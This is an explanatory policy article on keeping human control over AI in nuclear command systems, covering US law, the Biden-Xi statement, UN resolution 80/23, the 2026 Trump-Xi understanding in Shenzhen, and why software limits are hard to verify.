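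Congress wrote a related principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. It is US policy, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This covers what happens after the president decides, so it is relevant to the danger of a leader using machines to bypass officers who might refuse. But "should not compromise" is weaker than a ban, and the sentence sets no penalty. It also sets no minimum number of people, so one officer pressing a button might satisfy it.

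On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), he ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. He also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise its directive on autonomy in weapon systems so that AI respects the chain of command.

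A presidential memorandum binds the Pentagon, but the president can change it at any time. Respect for the chain of command protects a president from disobedient software but does not protect anyone from a reckless president, because a launcher that automatically carried out every valid order would fully respect that chain.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills the same month to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI. Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Congress had passed neither by late November.

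### The Biden-Xi statement

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is a political commitment with no means of enforcement. It is narrower than the 2022 promise by the three Western states because it covers only the decision. If a president ordered a counterattack because an AI system reported incoming missiles, a human would still have controlled the decision.

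### UN General Assembly resolution 80/23

Mexico took the issue to the United Nations in 2025. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, in which it "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. The resolution is not legally binding.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to tell other countries how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which leaves a government free to disclose nothing.

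The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The other three nuclear-armed states abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

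| State | Vote on 80/23 | Its own position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | Against | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders |
| United Kingdom | Against | "Human political control" at all times |
| France | Against | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
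| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Abstained | Decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use |
| Israel | Against | None listed |
| North Korea | Against | None listed |

*Positions from the Arms Control Association.*

Mexico had softened its draft to win support. When the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on it, Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states had rejected it anyway. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons. The United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records both statements.

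The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. A separate resolution led to three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva that June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

### The Shenzhen meetings of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

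"Any military decisions" could include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" excludes smaller operations and leaves room to dispute what counts as major. Neither phrase mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch would clearly be a major action. Both limits would allow an AI system that only advised a commander.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's state news agency reported a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes that report, gives no Chinese confirmation of Bessent's wording. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to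 keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin on 19 November, and the three issued a joint declaration. They affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the talks and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The full text, published in Greek in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI, so Russia is not a party to the understanding that Bessent described.

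In September, the United States and China agreed to another channel for discussing AI, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent had worked with a Chinese vice premier on a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI-related threats. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put their understanding in writing.

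### What "human in the loop" leaves undefined

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". This definition fits a soldier choosing which vehicle to hit better than it fits nuclear war, because an American president usually chooses from prepared plans, each with many targets picked by other people, perhaps with the help of software. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations.

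A usable rule would have to specify which decision the human makes. A government could call the Soviet Perimeter system human-controlled, because an official in a bunker reportedly had to act, or automated, because software had given that official the authority. Read literally, the American promise to keep a human in the loop for ending nuclear use might forbid software from halting a strike even after detecting that the order was false.

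The rule would also need to set how much time the person has. If a US president has ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles and software takes eight minutes to prepare a recommendation, a human has two minutes to question it. A guaranteed minimum would protect that time, but waiting might also use up the last chance to respond to a real attack. A government could reasonably reject a minimum that applies in every case but accept one for a first strike, when no missiles are on their way.

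Finally, because of automation bias, the person needs information from a source other than the system they are checking. For example, a hypothetical rule could require an officer to compare every missile warning with the original radar data for at least one minute before the warning reached the president. Because the rule specifies a decision, a time and a source, an auditor could find out whether officers had followed it.

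Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. In 2024 Russia opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The criticism is fair, and it is a good reason for governments to define the phrases.

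### A ban on AI launch authority, or wider limits

A narrow agreement would forbid any AI system from deciding on or ordering a nuclear launch. It should be the easiest to reach, because no state is known to have given AI that power and most nuclear states have already promised something similar. It would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but it would not stop a false warning from leading a president to give a valid launch order, which is a more likely way for today's AI to contribute to a nuclear war.

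Wider limits would cover AI that detects attacks, summarises intelligence or recommends responses. The nuclear states resist such limits for several reasons, which their delegates gave when explaining their votes on resolution 80/23 and a broader resolution on military AI.

France, Britain and the United States said resolution 80/23 ignored the benefits that AI could bring to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and China's reasoning was similar, according to Mennesson and Harjani. The benefits could be real, and Switzerland, which supported the resolution, also wanted the text to acknowledge that AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the General Assembly asked for human control of NC3 systems that contain AI, not for the removal of AI, and the three Western states had already promised human control of the actions that inform a launch decision.

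Those states could reply that the resolution applies to whole communications systems, so a strict reading might require human oversight of routine functions, such as software that switches a message to a working radio channel. A government could avoid this problem by listing the functions it would accept limits on.

Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Those states know the most about their own systems, but a mistaken launch decision could kill people in countries without nuclear weapons, which would have no part in those talks. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and how much they disclose. This matters in practice because a rule requiring two independent networks of warning sensors would be easier for the United States to meet than for a state with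 few satellites. Pakistan also wanted the resolution to cover nuclear risks from AI beyond NC3.

The United States also objects to international rules on AI in general. Its delegation explained its vote against the broader resolution by saying that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and "stifle innovation" (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. A government that refuses outside control on grounds of sovereignty can still adopt the same safeguard itself.

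Defining AI is also a problem. Mennesson and Harjani use the term for systems trained on large datasets and exclude programs that follow fixed rules. A limit based on that definition would not cover errors like NORAD's 1979 false alarm, which came from a training scenario on an ordinary computer system. A rule requiring an officer to check each warning against unprocessed sensor data would cover both kinds of software and still let a military use AI to catch mistakes.

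### Why inspectors cannot count software

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors can see. A missile is large, takes a long time to build and is launched from a silo, submarine or vehicle. A country can declare how many missiles it has, satellites can photograph the sites, and inspectors can visit some of them to check the declaration.

The parties to a treaty on AI would first have to agree on what to count, which would be difficult because the same model could summarise maintenance reports in one office and recommend targets in another. Whether a program can launch a weapon depends less on the program than on its connections and permissions.

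Inspectors would then have to find every copy. Satellites cannot photograph software, and a government can copy it to a hidden computer in minutes. Inspectors with access to a declared copy might still be unable to tell what it would do in a crisis, since even the designers of a large model cannot fully predict its behaviour.

The host could also change the software after the inspectors left. Inspectors can check that a program has not changed since an earlier inspection, without seeing its contents, by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file. But they cannot tell from a fingerprint whether the approved copy is the one connected to the launchers.

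An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a state has 100 launch centres and has secretly automated five of them. If inspectors choose 20 centres at random and always recognise an altered one, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68, or 68 per cent.

Now suppose the state has a 90 per cent chance of restoring the approved software at all five centres before the inspectors arrive. Their chance of finding a violation falls to

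0.68 × 0.10 ≈ 0.07, or 7 per cent.

Hiding five missiles at short notice would be much harder, and moving them might itself attract attention.

Secrecy is another obstacle to inspections. An inspector who understood a rival's launch network well enough to rule out automation might also learn how to disable it, which gives nuclear states a security reason, as well as a political one, to refuse full inspections. Secrecy laws could prevent officials from sharing the details even if their leaders wanted to.

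### What governments could check instead

Governments could check some of the procedures and equipment around the software. A state could invite foreign observers to a launch drill to see that two officers have to turn separate keys. If the keys close a physical circuit, an inspector could examine it without seeing any code. Such a visit would show that the manual route works, but it could not prove that the state has no hidden automatic route.

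Test results would be useful evidence about AI that gives advice. A military could disclose how often its warning software raised false alarms in exercises and how often officers believed them. But it could invent those figures, and accurate ones might reveal weaknesses. Two governments could reduce both problems by testing a commercial model together on fictional data. They would learn whether their testing methods give the same results, but not how each other's secret systems perform.

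Notifications would require less access. A government could warn others about a serious AI malfunction or a major exercise, or announce that it was giving AI a new role in its NC3. Other countries can check a notice about a missile test against what their satellites detect, but they usually have no similar way to check a notice about software. A notice could still prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, especially if officials had agreed beforehand whom to call and what to report.

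The governments could agree on shared definitions without any access to weapons. They could specify which decisions require a human, what that person must be able to see, and which changes require notification. Any later inspection would need these definitions so that inspectors know what counts as a violation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that governments have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

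Independent fail-safe reviews could examine secret systems that other countries will never be allowed to inspect. A government could publish the questions its reviewers asked and whether they found serious faults, without revealing the details. This would give other countries more assurance than a leader's promise, but it could not replace inspection because they would have to trust the reviewers.

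### Are unverified promises worth having?

Officials can use even an unverifiable promise within their own government. An officer can cite the policy when objecting to an automated launcher, and a legislator can ask why the military is paying for the launcher. The promise can also make a rival slightly less worried about facing an automated system, and so less tempted to build one. Mennesson and Harjani see resolution 80/23 as a starting point for gradually developing rules and confidence-building measures.

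A joint statement has preceded a treaty with inspections before. The Shenzhen declaration's sentence about nuclear war comes from President Reagan, who used it in his 1984 State of the Union address and repeated it in a joint US-Soviet statement in 1985, as Ozimek (2026) recounts in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, with inspections at each other's sites. Both governments also wanted an agreement and negotiated for years, so the sentence did not produce the treaty by itself. The treaty also covered missiles, which inspectors could count.

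Unverified promises of human control may make people feel safer without changing anything. A president who believes that a rival always has a careful human checking its warnings may take more risks in a crisis. If that human has only two minutes and a single AI-written summary, the president's confidence is misplaced. A government can also cite its promise about launch decisions to deflect questions about AI in early warning, where its use may be expanding. And a state that keeps its promise may give up a useful system while a rival secretly builds one.

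Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the Shenzhen sentence on nuclear war positive but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric." ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes resolution 80/23 as a move towards reducing risk, though one that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

Promises are most useful when they are specific enough for someone to notice a violation. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi probably required neither country to change anything. A country could instead promise that at least two people must act before any launch, and that one of them must have seen sensor data the AI did not process. The officers who run the system would know whether this was true, and some might object if it was not, though a foreign government would find it no easier to verify than the 2024 statement.
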